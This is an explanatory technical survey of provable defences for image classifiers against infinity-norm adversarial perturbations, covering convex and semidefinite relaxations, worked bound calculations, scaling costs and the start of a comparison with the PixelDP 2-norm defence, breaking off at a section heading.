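# Provable defences against infinity-norm perturbations: how they work, why they have stayed small, and how they compare with 2-norm defences

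## What an infinity-norm certificate guarantees and how robustness is measured

A provable defence, or certified defence, is a way of building a classifier so that, for many inputs, there is a proof that no small change to the input can alter the answer. For images, "small" is often measured by the infinity norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel value. A certificate at radius ε guarantees that the answer stays the same if an attacker changes each pixel value by at most ε, whatever method the attacker uses.

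Many of these defences come from robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics that looks for decisions that hold up in the worst case. The training procedure computes an upper bound on the damage an attacker could do, then adjusts the network to lower that bound. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) uses a convex relaxation to do this for networks of several layers. It replaces the set of outputs that a network can reach under attack with a larger convex set, over which the worst case is easier to bound. The networks have stayed small since. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares the leading methods on images of 32 or 64 pixels a side, using a seven-layer convolutional network that is the de facto standard for such comparisons.

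### Adversarial examples and the two norms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration of a network that recognises a picture of a panda but mislabels a copy that looks identical to the human eye.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy on its training images to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused that network no errors.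 Accuracy under random noise is therefore a poor measure of resistance to deliberate attacks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have the same weakness, so depth is not the cause.

A robustness proof must specify what the attacker may do. An image is a list x of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the attacker adds a change δ. The infinity norm of δ is its largest entry in absolute value, and the set of images within radius ε of x is a cube with sides of length 2ε. The 2-norm of δ is its Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), and the corresponding set is a ball. Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels, so an infinity-norm radius of 2/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to two levels, and 8/255 by up to about 3% of the full range. On MNIST, where strokes are nearly black and white, researchers use radii up to 0.3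 or 0.4. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK* that the task becomes impossible at 0.5, because the attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey.

The usual radii are below that limit and allow a perfect classifier, at least on the images in the datasets. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) cites measurements showing that, in the infinity norm, differently labelled images are more than twice 0.369 apart on MNIST and more than twice 0.106 apart on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Since 0.106 is about 27/255, cubes of radius 8/255 around two CIFAR-10 images of different classes never meet. Low certified accuracy at 8/255 must therefore come from the networks, the training or the proofs.

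Both norms are crude proxies for whether two images look the same to a person. A slight rotation makes no important difference to a viewer but can change individual pixel values greatly, so an infinity-norm certificate does not cover it.

### The margin and the min-max problem

Most of the work concerns ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and then sets every negative result to zero; that last step is the ReLU. In symbols, with z₁ = x:

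ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ,  zᵢ = max(ẑᵢ, 0)

The final layer omits the ReLU and gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The margin against a rival class is the correct class's score minus the rival's. If the smallest margin over the whole cube is positive, no permitted change can make the rival outscore the correct class. A full certificate requires this check for every rival, so ten classes require nine checks.

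Such a certificate holds for one image at one radius, and each new image needs a new proof. A proof can also show that a wrong prediction is stable, so the accuracy figures below count only images that the network classifies correctly.

Training for robustness has a standard formulation, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took from robust optimisation:

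minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the correct label and L for the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the defender solves the outer minimisation, which differs from ordinary training only in that it uses the loss on the worst version of each image.

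The inner problem is easy for a linear classifier. If the margin is w·x + b, the attacker shifts each value by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A ReLU network is also linear as long as the input to each ReLU stays on one side of zero. The problem becomes hard when some ReLUs are unstable, meaning their input can be negative or positive within the cube. Each unstable ReLU splits the problem in two, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ linear problems. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every case. Approximation is also hard, since according to Li and colleagues, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius unless P = NP.

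How long verification takes in practice depends on the network. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) reports times for a complete verifier, which finds either a proof or a counterexample if given enough time, on two MNIST networks with 4,804 ReLUs each. The network trained with Wong and Kolter's method had an average of 121 unstable ReLUs per image at radius 0.1, and the verifier took 3.5 seconds per image. The network trained against an attack had 546 unstable ReLUs per image, and the verifier took 136 seconds.

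### Attacks and relaxations

An attack approaches the inner maximum from below. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, x + ε·sign(∇ₓL), which would be optimal if the loss were linear in the image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and after each one moves the image back into the cube:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where Π is the projection onto the cube. Adversarial training puts PGD inside the training loop: it replaces each training image with the attacked version and then takes an ordinary training step.

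Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is close to the best possible gradient-based attack. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence about gradient-based attacks but, as they acknowledged, it does not rule out an isolated high-loss point that gradients fail to reach.

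A relaxation works from the other side. It admits all the outputs the network can really produce and some that it cannot, so the smallest margin over the larger set is a lower bound on the true one. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. If it is negative, the image may be vulnerable or the bound may be loose, and the relaxation alone cannot tell which. Feeding the lower bounds into the loss gives an upper bound on the worst loss, so for every image:

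loss at the attacked image ≤ worst loss within the radius ≤ loss computed from the bounds

Adversarial training lowers the error under attack, but the true robust error can stay high without anybody noticing. Certified training lowers the certified error, which forces the true robust error down because it is an upper bound on it. However, this also penalises the network for any slack in the bound, which can be large. On MNIST networks not trained with a particular verifier in mind, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified radius in the infinity norm was less than half the true one. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) report in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that after adversarial training, the share of images that can be proved robust usually stays low for all the relaxations they considered.

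### Three accuracies

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after a particular attack of radius ε. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust at ε. True robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy, because each proof is valid, and at most the accuracy under attack, because each successful attack is a real counterexample.

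Tjeng and colleagues found the true robust accuracy of a few small networks. The table gives accuracies calculated from their error rates for one MNIST architecture, which has two convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer. A separate network was trained for each radius using Wong and Kolter's method.

| Radius ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Certified by the relaxation |
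|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

The attack and certificate results differ by 1.7 percentage points at radius 0.1, where either is good enough for most purposes. At radius 0.4 they differ by 23 points, and PGD overstates the network's robustness by almost 10 points. These networks were trained on the same relaxation that was used to certify them, so the last column shows that relaxation in a favourable case.

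Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. The network for radius 0.3 scores 65% with the relaxation and 74% with the complete verifier. Comparisons between papers have to account for the verifier and its time limit, since a complete verifier that runs out of time leaves an image unproved. Kaulen and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds per image. They also tuned the training settings on the test set, a practice they call common in the field and clearly problematic. When they tuned on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set instead, the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy was worse for every method.

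Some certificates have a small chance of being wrong. Randomised smoothing, for example, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, and its guarantees hold with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. The certified accuracies in the table above come from deterministic methods.

### Datasets, and converting one norm into the other

Five image collections account for most of the results.

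| Dataset | Content | Image size | Input values d | √d | Training images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28×28, grey | 784 | 28 | 60,000 | 10 |
| SVHN | house numbers in street photographs | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 55.4 | 73,257 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 55.4 | 50,000 | 10 |
| Tiny ImageNet | a reduced ImageNet | 64×64, colour | 12,288 | 110.9 | 100,000 | 200 |
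| ImageNet | photographs of objects and animals | usually cropped to 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 388 | about 1.28 million | 1,000 |

"Dataset size" can mean the resolution, the number of images or the number of classes, and these do not always increase together. For example, MNIST has more training images than CIFAR-10 but about a quarter as many values in each. Higher resolution means more inputs and, in a convolutional network, more ReLUs, so it adds the most work for methods that bound every unit. Training and testing time grow in proportion to the number of images. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, a verifier could take up to 116 days on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. More classes mean more incorrect classes to rule out for each image, 999 in the case of ImageNet.

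Resolution also determines how an infinity-norm radius converts to a 2-norm radius. If no value changes by more than ε, the squared 2-norm of the change is at most dε², so the cube of allowed changes fits inside a ball of radius ε√d. This is the smallest ball that contains the cube, because changing every value by exactly ε reaches a corner at that distance. For CIFAR-10, an infinity-norm radius of 2/255 therefore becomes 0.43 in the 2-norm, and 8/255 becomes 1.74. For ImageNet at 224×224, even 1/255 becomes 1.52. For MNIST, 0.3 becomes 8.4, which is too large to be a sensible 2-norm radius because the closest two digits in the dataset are only about 3.24 apart in the 2-norm, as measured in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018).

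An infinity-norm certificate of radius ε guarantees only a 2-norm radius of ε, because a 2-norm attacker may put the whole perturbation into a single value. For example, a certificate at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 guarantees a 2-norm radius of about 0.008. For inputs with d values, *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) gives conversion factors of 1 from the infinity norm to the 2-norm and √d in the other direction, where the radius must be divided by the factor. A 2-norm certificate of radius 2.0 on ImageNet therefore guarantees an infinity-norm radius of about 1.3/255.

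A second conversion, which is easy to mistake for a guarantee, matches the two norms by volume. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* uses a 2-norm ball with roughly the same volume as the infinity-norm cube, which gives a radius of ε√(d/π). This turns 0.1 on MNIST into 1.58 and 2/255 on CIFAR-10 into 36/255, or 0.14. (The CIFAR-10 figure fits the formula only if d counts the 1,024 pixels; with all 3,072 colour values it would be about 63/255.) Both 2-norm radii later became standard settings in Li and colleagues' leaderboard. Although the ball and the cube have similar volumes, neither contains the other. On CIFAR-10, the cube's corners are three times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so a 2-norm proof at 36/255 covers infinity-norm changes only up to about 0.65/255.

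## 2017–2018: the first trainable certificates, by convex relaxation

By 2017, complete verifiers could determine whether a small network was robust at a given image, but they were much too slow to run at every step of training. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) reported in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* that verifying one image could take several hours or longer, even for networks with a few hundred hidden units. Their paper and independent work by Wong and Kolter replaced the exact answer with a bound that is quick to compute and can be differentiated, so gradient descent can improve the bound and the classifier together.

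### A semidefinite bound for one hidden layer

The bound of Raghunathan and colleagues generalises the rule for linear classifiers, where an attacker can lower the margin by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a neural network, the gradient of the margin replaces the weights. The gradient varies over the cube, but the margin falls by at most ε times the gradient's largest 1-norm (the sum of its absolute entries) in the cube.

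With one hidden layer the gradient has a simple form. Let W hold the weights into the hidden units, and let v be the difference between the two classes' output weights. Each ReLU has slope 0 when it is off and slope 1 when it is on, and the gradient depends on the image only through these slopes. Raghunathan and colleagues let every slope take any value from 0 to 1, including combinations that no image in the cube produces. The largest 1-norm is then at most

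max of tᵀWᵀdiag(v)s, with each entry of t in [−1, 1] and each entry of s in [0, 1]

where s lists the slopes, and t supplies the signs that turn the entries of the gradient into absolute values. This closely resembles MAXCUT, an NP-hard problem about dividing a graph in two, and they borrowed a celebrated approximation to it. The approximation collects the products of all pairs of variables into a matrix and keeps only two facts about that matrix: it is positive semidefinite, and its diagonal entries are at most 1. Maximising over all such matrices is a semidefinite programme, a convex problem whose optimum is never below the value sought.

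The programme depends on the network's weights but not on the image, so one solution for each pair of classes covers the whole test set. Ten digits make 45 pairs, and a standard solver took about ten minutes on each. To avoid running the solver during training, the method uses the dual problem, where any candidate solution gives a valid bound. The step that takes the most computation is then finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix.

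They trained a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST. Its clean error was 4.2%, and PGD at radius 0.1 raised this to about 16%. The certificates guaranteed that no attack at that radius could raise it above 35%. That last figure is the guaranteed error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture had only 11% error under PGD, but its semidefinite bound was far higher, so the bound was useful only for the network trained on it.

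The derivation needs a network with a single hidden layer, and the experiments used only fully connected ones. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) later gave another semidefinite relaxation, for arbitrary ReLU networks. It certifies networks after training, and it gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without the relaxation. Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation extended certified training to deeper, convolutional networks.

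### The reachable set and the triangle relaxation

Wong and Kolter use the term "adversarial polytope" for the set of score vectors that the network can output for inputs in the cube. This set is not convex for a network of several layers, so they enclose it in a larger convex set by relaxing each ReLU separately.

Suppose a ReLU's input ẑ is known to lie between a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u. If both bounds are on the same side of zero, the ReLU is already linear and needs no loosening. For an unstable ReLU, with ℓ < 0 < u, the graph of output against input is a bent line from (ℓ, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The relaxation admits every point in the triangle with those corners:

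z ≥ 0,  z ≥ ẑ,  z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between ℓ and u. The error is largest at ẑ = 0, where the real output is 0 but the triangle allows anything up to −uℓ/(u − ℓ). This error grows as the bounds on ẑ widen, so wide bounds make the relaxation loose.

Ehlers had already used these three inequalities in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), as part of a complete verifier, where they rule out many combinations of on and off units at once. He computed initial values of ℓ and u by interval arithmetic, then tightened them by solving further linear programmes. Wong and Kolter dropped the search and kept the relaxation, which gives up completeness but leaves a single convex problem for each image and rival class. Linear relaxations are still a common basis for verification, and *Shifting-based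 Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) develops them for activation functions other than the ReLU.

With k for the last layer, the scores are ẑₖ. Let c be a vector with 1 for the correct class, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere, so that cᵀẑₖ is the margin. The smallest margin over the relaxed set is the answer to this problem:

minimise cᵀẑₖ subject to

- x − ε ≤ z₁ ≤ x + ε, for every input value
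- ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ, for every layer
- z = 0 for each ReLU that is always off, and z = ẑ for each that is always on
- the three triangle inequalities for each unstable ReLU

The objective and all the constraints are linear, so this is a linear programme.

### An example with two hidden units

In a small example, two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1, so together they range over the cube of radius 1 around (0, 0). The hidden units are h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and h₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0), and the margin is 3.5 − h₁ − h₂.

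The true worst case can be found by hand. When both units are on, their sum is 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one is on, the sum is that unit's input, which is also at most 2. The smallest margin is therefore 1.5, so no permitted change alters the answer.

In the relaxation, the input to each unit ranges from −2 to 2, so both ReLUs are unstable and the upper edge of each triangle is z ≤ ẑ/2 + 1. Adding the two upper edges gives

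h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

and the margin is at least 0.5. The linear programme reaches this value at the point (1, 0), where both units have input 1 and real output 1, but each triangle allows 1.5. The relaxation has lost a whole unit of margin, two thirds of what was there. The bound is still positive, so the input is certified.

Plain interval arithmetic fails to certify the same input. It uses only the fact that each hidden unit lies between 0 and 2, so the lower bound on the margin is 3.5 − 4 = −0.5. The triangles give a tighter bound because they limit each unit's output in terms of the inputs, so x₂ cancels when the two edges are added.

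The semidefinite bound does better still in this case, at about 1.09. With the slopes free to vary, the 1-norm of the gradient is at most 2, which would give the exact answer of 1.5, but the semidefinite step raises that 2 to 1 + √2. The linear relaxation can do better on other inputs because it is exact at units that are stable over the whole cube, while the semidefinite bound lets even those units switch on and off.

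### The dual as a backward pass

Solving the linear programme with a standard solver is far too slow for training. The programme has variables for every unit in the network, and 100 passes over MNIST's 60,000 training images, with nine incorrect classes to check for each image, would require solving 54 million such programmes. Wong and Kolter instead use the dual, a maximisation problem in which any feasible solution gives a lower bound on the original minimum. A reasonably good feasible solution that is quick to compute is therefore enough for a valid proof.

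They showed that the candidates have the structure of a neural network run backwards. The computation starts from the scores and works towards the image:

νₖ = −c

ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀνᵢ₊₁

At each ReLU, the value ν̂ coming back becomes a new value ν according to the state of the unit:

- always off: ν = 0
- always on: ν = ν̂
- unstable: ν = ν̂·u/(u − ℓ) if ν̂ is positive, and ν = αν̂ if ν̂ is negative, for any α between 0 and 1

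This is almost the backpropagation that computes gradients in ordinary training. The difference lies in the unstable units, which pass back a fraction of the signal where backpropagation would pass all or nothing. The bound on the margin is then

J = − Σᵢ νᵢ₊₁ᵀbᵢ − xᵀν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ ℓ·max(ν, 0)

where the last sum runs over the unstable ReLUs.

The first two terms give the margin at the unperturbed image for a linear network, in which a straight line through zero replaces every ReLU. The third is the most an attacker can reduce that margin, calculated by the same rule as for a linear classifier. The fourth is negative, because ℓ is negative, and accounts for the height of the triangles' upper edges. If no ReLU is unstable, the fourth term is zero and the bound is exact.

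The formula gives 0.5 for the example in a few lines. The margin is the only output, so c = 1 and ν₃ = −1. Both output weights are −1, so ν̂₂ = (1, 1). Both ReLUs have u/(u − ℓ) = 2/4, so ν₂ = (½, ½). Passing this back through the first layer adds the two values for x₁ and subtracts them for x₂, which gives ν̂₁ = (1, 0), with 1-norm 1. The output bias contributes 3.5, the image is zero, the attacker's term is −1 × 1, and the two unstable units contribute −2 × ½ each:

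J = 3.5 − 0 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0.5

This equals the optimum of the linear programme. The free number α did not enter the calculation because both values of ν̂₂ were positive. A higher output from either unit would therefore reduce the margin, so only the upper edges of the triangles mattered. When a higher output would increase the margin, the attacker wants the output low, and α is the slope of the line that bounds it from below. Every choice of α gives a valid lower bound on the margin, but some bounds are looser than others. For example, if the margin were 3.5 − h₁ + h₂, its true minimum would be 1.5, and the formula would give 1.5 for any α up to ½ but only 0.5 for α = 1.

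Optimising α separately for each image would tighten the bound but slow training. Wong and Kolter fix it at u/(u − ℓ), which makes the lower limit parallel to the upper edge. Each unstable ReLU then multiplies the returning signal by the same fraction whatever the signal's sign, so the whole backward pass is linear. The algorithm for the hidden units relies on this linearity.

The same derivation covers other norms. Only the third term changes, where the dual of the norm that limits the attacker replaces the 1-norm. The 2-norm is its own dual, so for a 2-norm attacker the third term uses the 2-norm. Wong and Kolter ran experiments only for the infinity norm.

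### Bounds for the hidden units

The method so far assumes that ℓ and u are known for each ReLU. For the first hidden layer, they follow from the linear rule. A perturbation can change a unit's input by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, so ℓ and u are the input's value at the unperturbed image minus and plus that amount. In the example, ℓ = −2 and u = 2.

Wong and Kolter reuse the dual formula to bound deeper layers. The formula gives a lower bound on any linear function of a layer's values, not just a margin, so they can apply it to a hidden unit's input as if that input were the network's output. Applying it to the negative of the input gives the upper bound. The algorithm works forwards through the network. It bounds the second layer, uses those bounds to build the triangles there, uses the triangles to bound the third layer, and so on up to the scores.

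The example shows why the quality of these bounds matters. Suppose 3.5 − h₁ − h₂ is now the input to a ReLU in a longer network. The input's true range is 1.5 to 3.5. The dual formula gives 0.5 to 4.5, and interval arithmetic gives −0.5 to 3.5. The dual's upper bound is looser because the choice of α is fixed, but its lower bound is positive, so the ReLU counts as always on and needs no triangle. Under interval arithmetic the ReLU counts as unstable, and the unnecessary triangle adds slack to every later layer.

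The difference can become very large over several layers. Wong and Kolter drew random weights for a network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 units and two outputs. At radius 0.05, the first output's true range was 1.81 to 1.85, and their convex set matched this closely. Bounds computed layer by layer, with every unit free to vary independently within its range, ran from −11.68 to 13.47. They concluded that such bounds were of no particular use for robust classification. That conclusion was about a network with random weights, so it doesn't show how the simpler bounds behave on a network trained to keep them narrow. Their own bound also loosened on these random networks as the radius grew to 0.25, because more ReLUs became unstable and each triangle grew larger.

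### Training on the bound

The loss function in ordinary training takes the network's scores. Wong and Kolter give it pessimistic scores instead: zero for the correct class and −J for each rival, where J is the lower bound on the margin against that rival. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, depends only on differences between scores, so it becomes

log(1 + Σ exp(−J)), summed over the rivals

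and this is never smaller than the loss at the worst image in the cube. With two classes and the margins of the example, the loss is 0.03 at the unperturbed input, 0.20 at the true worst case and 0.47 according to the bound. With more classes there is a further source of slack, since the formula grants the attacker a different perturbation against each rival when a real attacker has to choose one.

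Every step is differentiable, including the computation of ℓ and u, so standard software can minimise this loss by gradient descent. On MNIST, training at radius 0.1 got stuck from some random initialisations, but it succeeded from all of those same initialisations when the radius began at 0.05 and rose in equal steps over the first half of training.

Training on the bound also changes the network so that the bound is easier to compute. The linear relaxation is exact for stable ReLUs, and in the trained MNIST network few ReLUs were unstable in any layer. About 90% of the units in the last hidden layer were always off. The drawback is that the term ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ acts like the kind of penalty on large weights that drives many of them to exactly zero. Some of the MNIST network's convolutional filters were all zeros. According to *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, this is typical even of high-capacity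 networks, so much of their capacity goes unused.

Separate bounds for each rival class also let training treat some mistakes as worse than others. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) weighted each rival class's term in the loss by the harm of that mistake, because passing a malicious program as harmless, for example, does more damage than flagging a harmless one as malicious. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this substantially reduced the guaranteed error for the more harmful mistakes and kept overall classification accuracy about the same.

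After training, the same calculation can also test whether the network's prediction for a new, unlabelled input is stable over the cube. If it is, the input cannot be an attacked version of an image to which the network gives a different, correct label. Flagging every input that lacks a certificate therefore catches all adversarial examples within the radius, but it also flags some harmless inputs.

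### Experiments and results

Wong and Kolter tested the method on MNIST, SVHN, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST) and HAR, a dataset of human activity recorded with smartphones. They used the same architecture for the three image datasets. It has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 channels, each halving the resolution, followed by a fully connected layer of 100 units and the ten outputs. On MNIST, the network has 4,804 hidden units and 166,406 parameters. For HAR they used a single fully connected hidden layer of 500 units.

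| Dataset | Radius ε | Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | on the bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | on the bound | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR | 0.05 | on the bound | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
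| SVHN | 0.01 | ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | on the bound | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

The SVHN figures come from the paper's table of results; its text gives a slightly higher guaranteed error, 42.09%.

The most striking result was on MNIST, where the method lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 percentage points but achieved a guaranteed error of 5.8%, compared with the 35% that Raghunathan and colleagues had reported at the same radius. Most of the improvement came from the architecture. When Wong and Kolter trained the 500-unit fully connected network with their own method, its guaranteed error was 26%. The linear bound accounts for about 9 points of the gain, and the change to a deeper convolutional network, which the original semidefinite method could not handle, accounts for about 20.

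On that shared architecture, the network trained on the linear bound had the better guarantee, but its error under PGD was 22%, compared with 15% for the network trained on the semidefinite bound. Each bound gave almost no guarantee for the network trained on the other. The linear bound put the guaranteed error of the semidefinite-trained network at 99%, and the semidefinite bound put that of the linear-trained network at 93%. A high guaranteed error is therefore weak evidence of poor robustness when the network was trained some other way.

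A perfect verifier could have reduced the guaranteed error of these networks by at most the gap between the last two columns of the table, which is 1.7 points on MNIST, 2.9 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.4 on HAR and 6.9 on SVHN. On HAR the bound stayed within 0.6 points of the error under a one-step attack even at training radii up to 0.5, but by then the network misclassified 47% of clean inputs. A tight bound on a network with a single hidden layer is also weaker evidence than a tight bound on one with several, because slack can build up across layers.

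The larger losses were in the classifiers themselves. On Fashion-MNIST, the clean error more than doubled. On SVHN, it was already 16% after ordinary training, and the radius was only 0.01, about 2.6/255. Wong and Kolter saw no overfitting on Fashion-MNIST and suspected that the network had too little capacity. They thought the SVHN learning curves showed the same problem and that a larger model was needed. Using one was difficult because the computation needed for the bounds rises steeply with the size of the network.

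They also computed, for each MNIST test image, the largest radius at which the dual formula still gives a certificate, which took five or six steps of Newton's method. For correctly classified images, this radius was around 0.007 after ordinary training and around 0.1 after training on the bound. Training on the bound used a radius of 0.1, so the certificates extended little beyond the training radius.

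### Why the cost grows quadratically

The dual formula takes little computation for the final margin. One backward pass per rival class produces ν̂₁, a list with one number for each input value, and adding up the absolute values takes almost no time. Most of the computation goes to the hidden units, because each needs its own bounds ℓ and u, and therefore its own version of ν̂₁.

Some terms in J, such as the contribution of the biases, are plain sums, so the algorithm can add them up as it goes and carry a single running total for each unit through the network. The 1-norm term requires the absolute value of each entry, and an entry's sign can change as further layers mix positive and negative contributions, so the algorithm has to keep all the entries separate until the end. It does this by feeding an identity matrix through the network, which amounts to one pass for each input value, with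 a 1 in that position and 0 everywhere else. The term for the unstable ReLUs keeps only positive values, so its entries must also stay separate, and it needs a further pass starting from each unstable ReLU.

The number of passes is therefore the number of input values plus the number of unstable ReLUs, and the computation in each pass grows with the size of the network. If a fixed share of the hidden units is unstable, doubling the network doubles both and quadruples the total computation. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* describes the worst case as quadratic, as do Zhang and Evans, who conclude that the method scales only to small networks. An exact calculation for a 2-norm attacker would also need every entry of ν̂₁, so the quadratic growth is not due solely to the infinity norm.

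For MNIST, the inputs alone require 784 passes. Tjeng and colleagues counted 121 unstable ReLUs per image on a network of this type, which would bring the total to about 900. This is consistent with Wong and Kolter's running time of about five hours for 100 epochs on a single Titan X graphics card, which they estimated was two to three orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training.

In the conclusion of their paper, they name scalability as one of two main directions for improvement (the other is attacks that simple norm bounds do not describe). They explain that the identity matrix amounts to an extra sample for every input dimension, with more at the intermediate layers for each unstable unit. They call computing the bounds exactly in this way "completely infeasible" for domains like ImageNet. They did not rule out certified training on ImageNet, and suggested bottleneck layers that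 shrink the input early, other dual bounds, and random projections, which their follow-up paper adopted within months. They also argued that the computation was "not fundamentally combinatorial". Its quadratic growth is a serious obstacle, but the computation for complete verifiers can double with each additional unstable ReLU.

A rough calculation supports their assessment. Enlarging the MNIST network's input to 224×224 colour pixels would multiply the number of input values by 192 and the number of convolutional units by 64, so the work per image would grow about 12,000 times. ImageNet also has about 21 times as many training images as MNIST. Training would therefore take more than a century on the same graphics card, instead of five hours, for a network with only two convolutional layers.

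When Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) looked for a certified defence to compare with their own, PixelDP, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, they identified two practical barriers to using Wong and Kolter's method. It required a lot of computation, and it did not yet support some types of layer that large networks use, such as batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using statistics from a batch of images. They therefore attacked PixelDP alongside the largest model that Wong and Kolter had released, the SVHN network with two convolutional layers and a 100-unit hidden layer, which they called RobustOpt.

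## 2018: the first comparison with a defence that certifies in the 2-norm

PixelDP adds random noise at or near the input, runs the network many times with fresh noise each time, and averages the scores. Its guarantee comes from a theorem about the noise, which limits how far a small change to the image can move those averages. PixelDP does not need to compute bounds on individual units, the step that made Wong and Kolter's training slow. Lecuyer and colleagues presented it as the first certified defence to scale to ImageNet. They concentrated on the 2-norm, so their comparison with RobustOpt also compared two norms.

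### From privacy to robustness

The theorem comes from differential privacy, a framework for publishing results computed from a database without revealing much about any one record. It adds randomness to the computation so that changing one record can change the probability of any result only slightly. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records, and used the same mathematics to limit the effect of a small perturbation rather than to protect privacy. In slides for a 2019 conference talk, they described the aim as a network with "bounded maximum score changes".

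Let A be a network with noise inside it, and let x and x′ be two images that differ by at most L in the chosen norm. Differential privacy requires that, for every set S of possible outputs,

P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ exp(κ)·P(A(x′) ∈ S) + τ

The closer κ and τ are to zero, the less the output can depend on the difference between the two images. (Privacy researchers usually write ε and δ for κ and τ, but those letters already stand for the perturbation radius and the perturbation.)

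PixelDP predicts the class with the highest expected score, meaning the average over all possible noise. The scores here lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The expected value of such a score is the integral, over t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the score exceeds t. Applying the inequality at every t and integrating gives, for each class k,

E[Aₖ(x)] ≤ exp(κ)·E[Aₖ(x′)] + τ

The same holds with x and x′ exchanged. If the winning class has expected score p on the original image, its score on the attacked image is therefore at least (p − τ)/exp(κ). If the runner-up has expected score q, no rival can rise above exp(κ)·q + τ. The prediction is safe when the winner's lower limit exceeds the rivals' upper limit, which rearranges to

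p > exp(2κ)·q + (1 + exp(κ))·τ

Lecuyer and colleagues used κ = 1 and τ = 0.05 for their main networks, so the condition becomes p > 7.39q + 0.19. Scores of 0.92 and 0.08 pass, because the right-hand side is then 0.78. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 fail by a wide margin. If only two classes have nonzero scores, the winner needs just over 0.90.

### Noise and the certified radius

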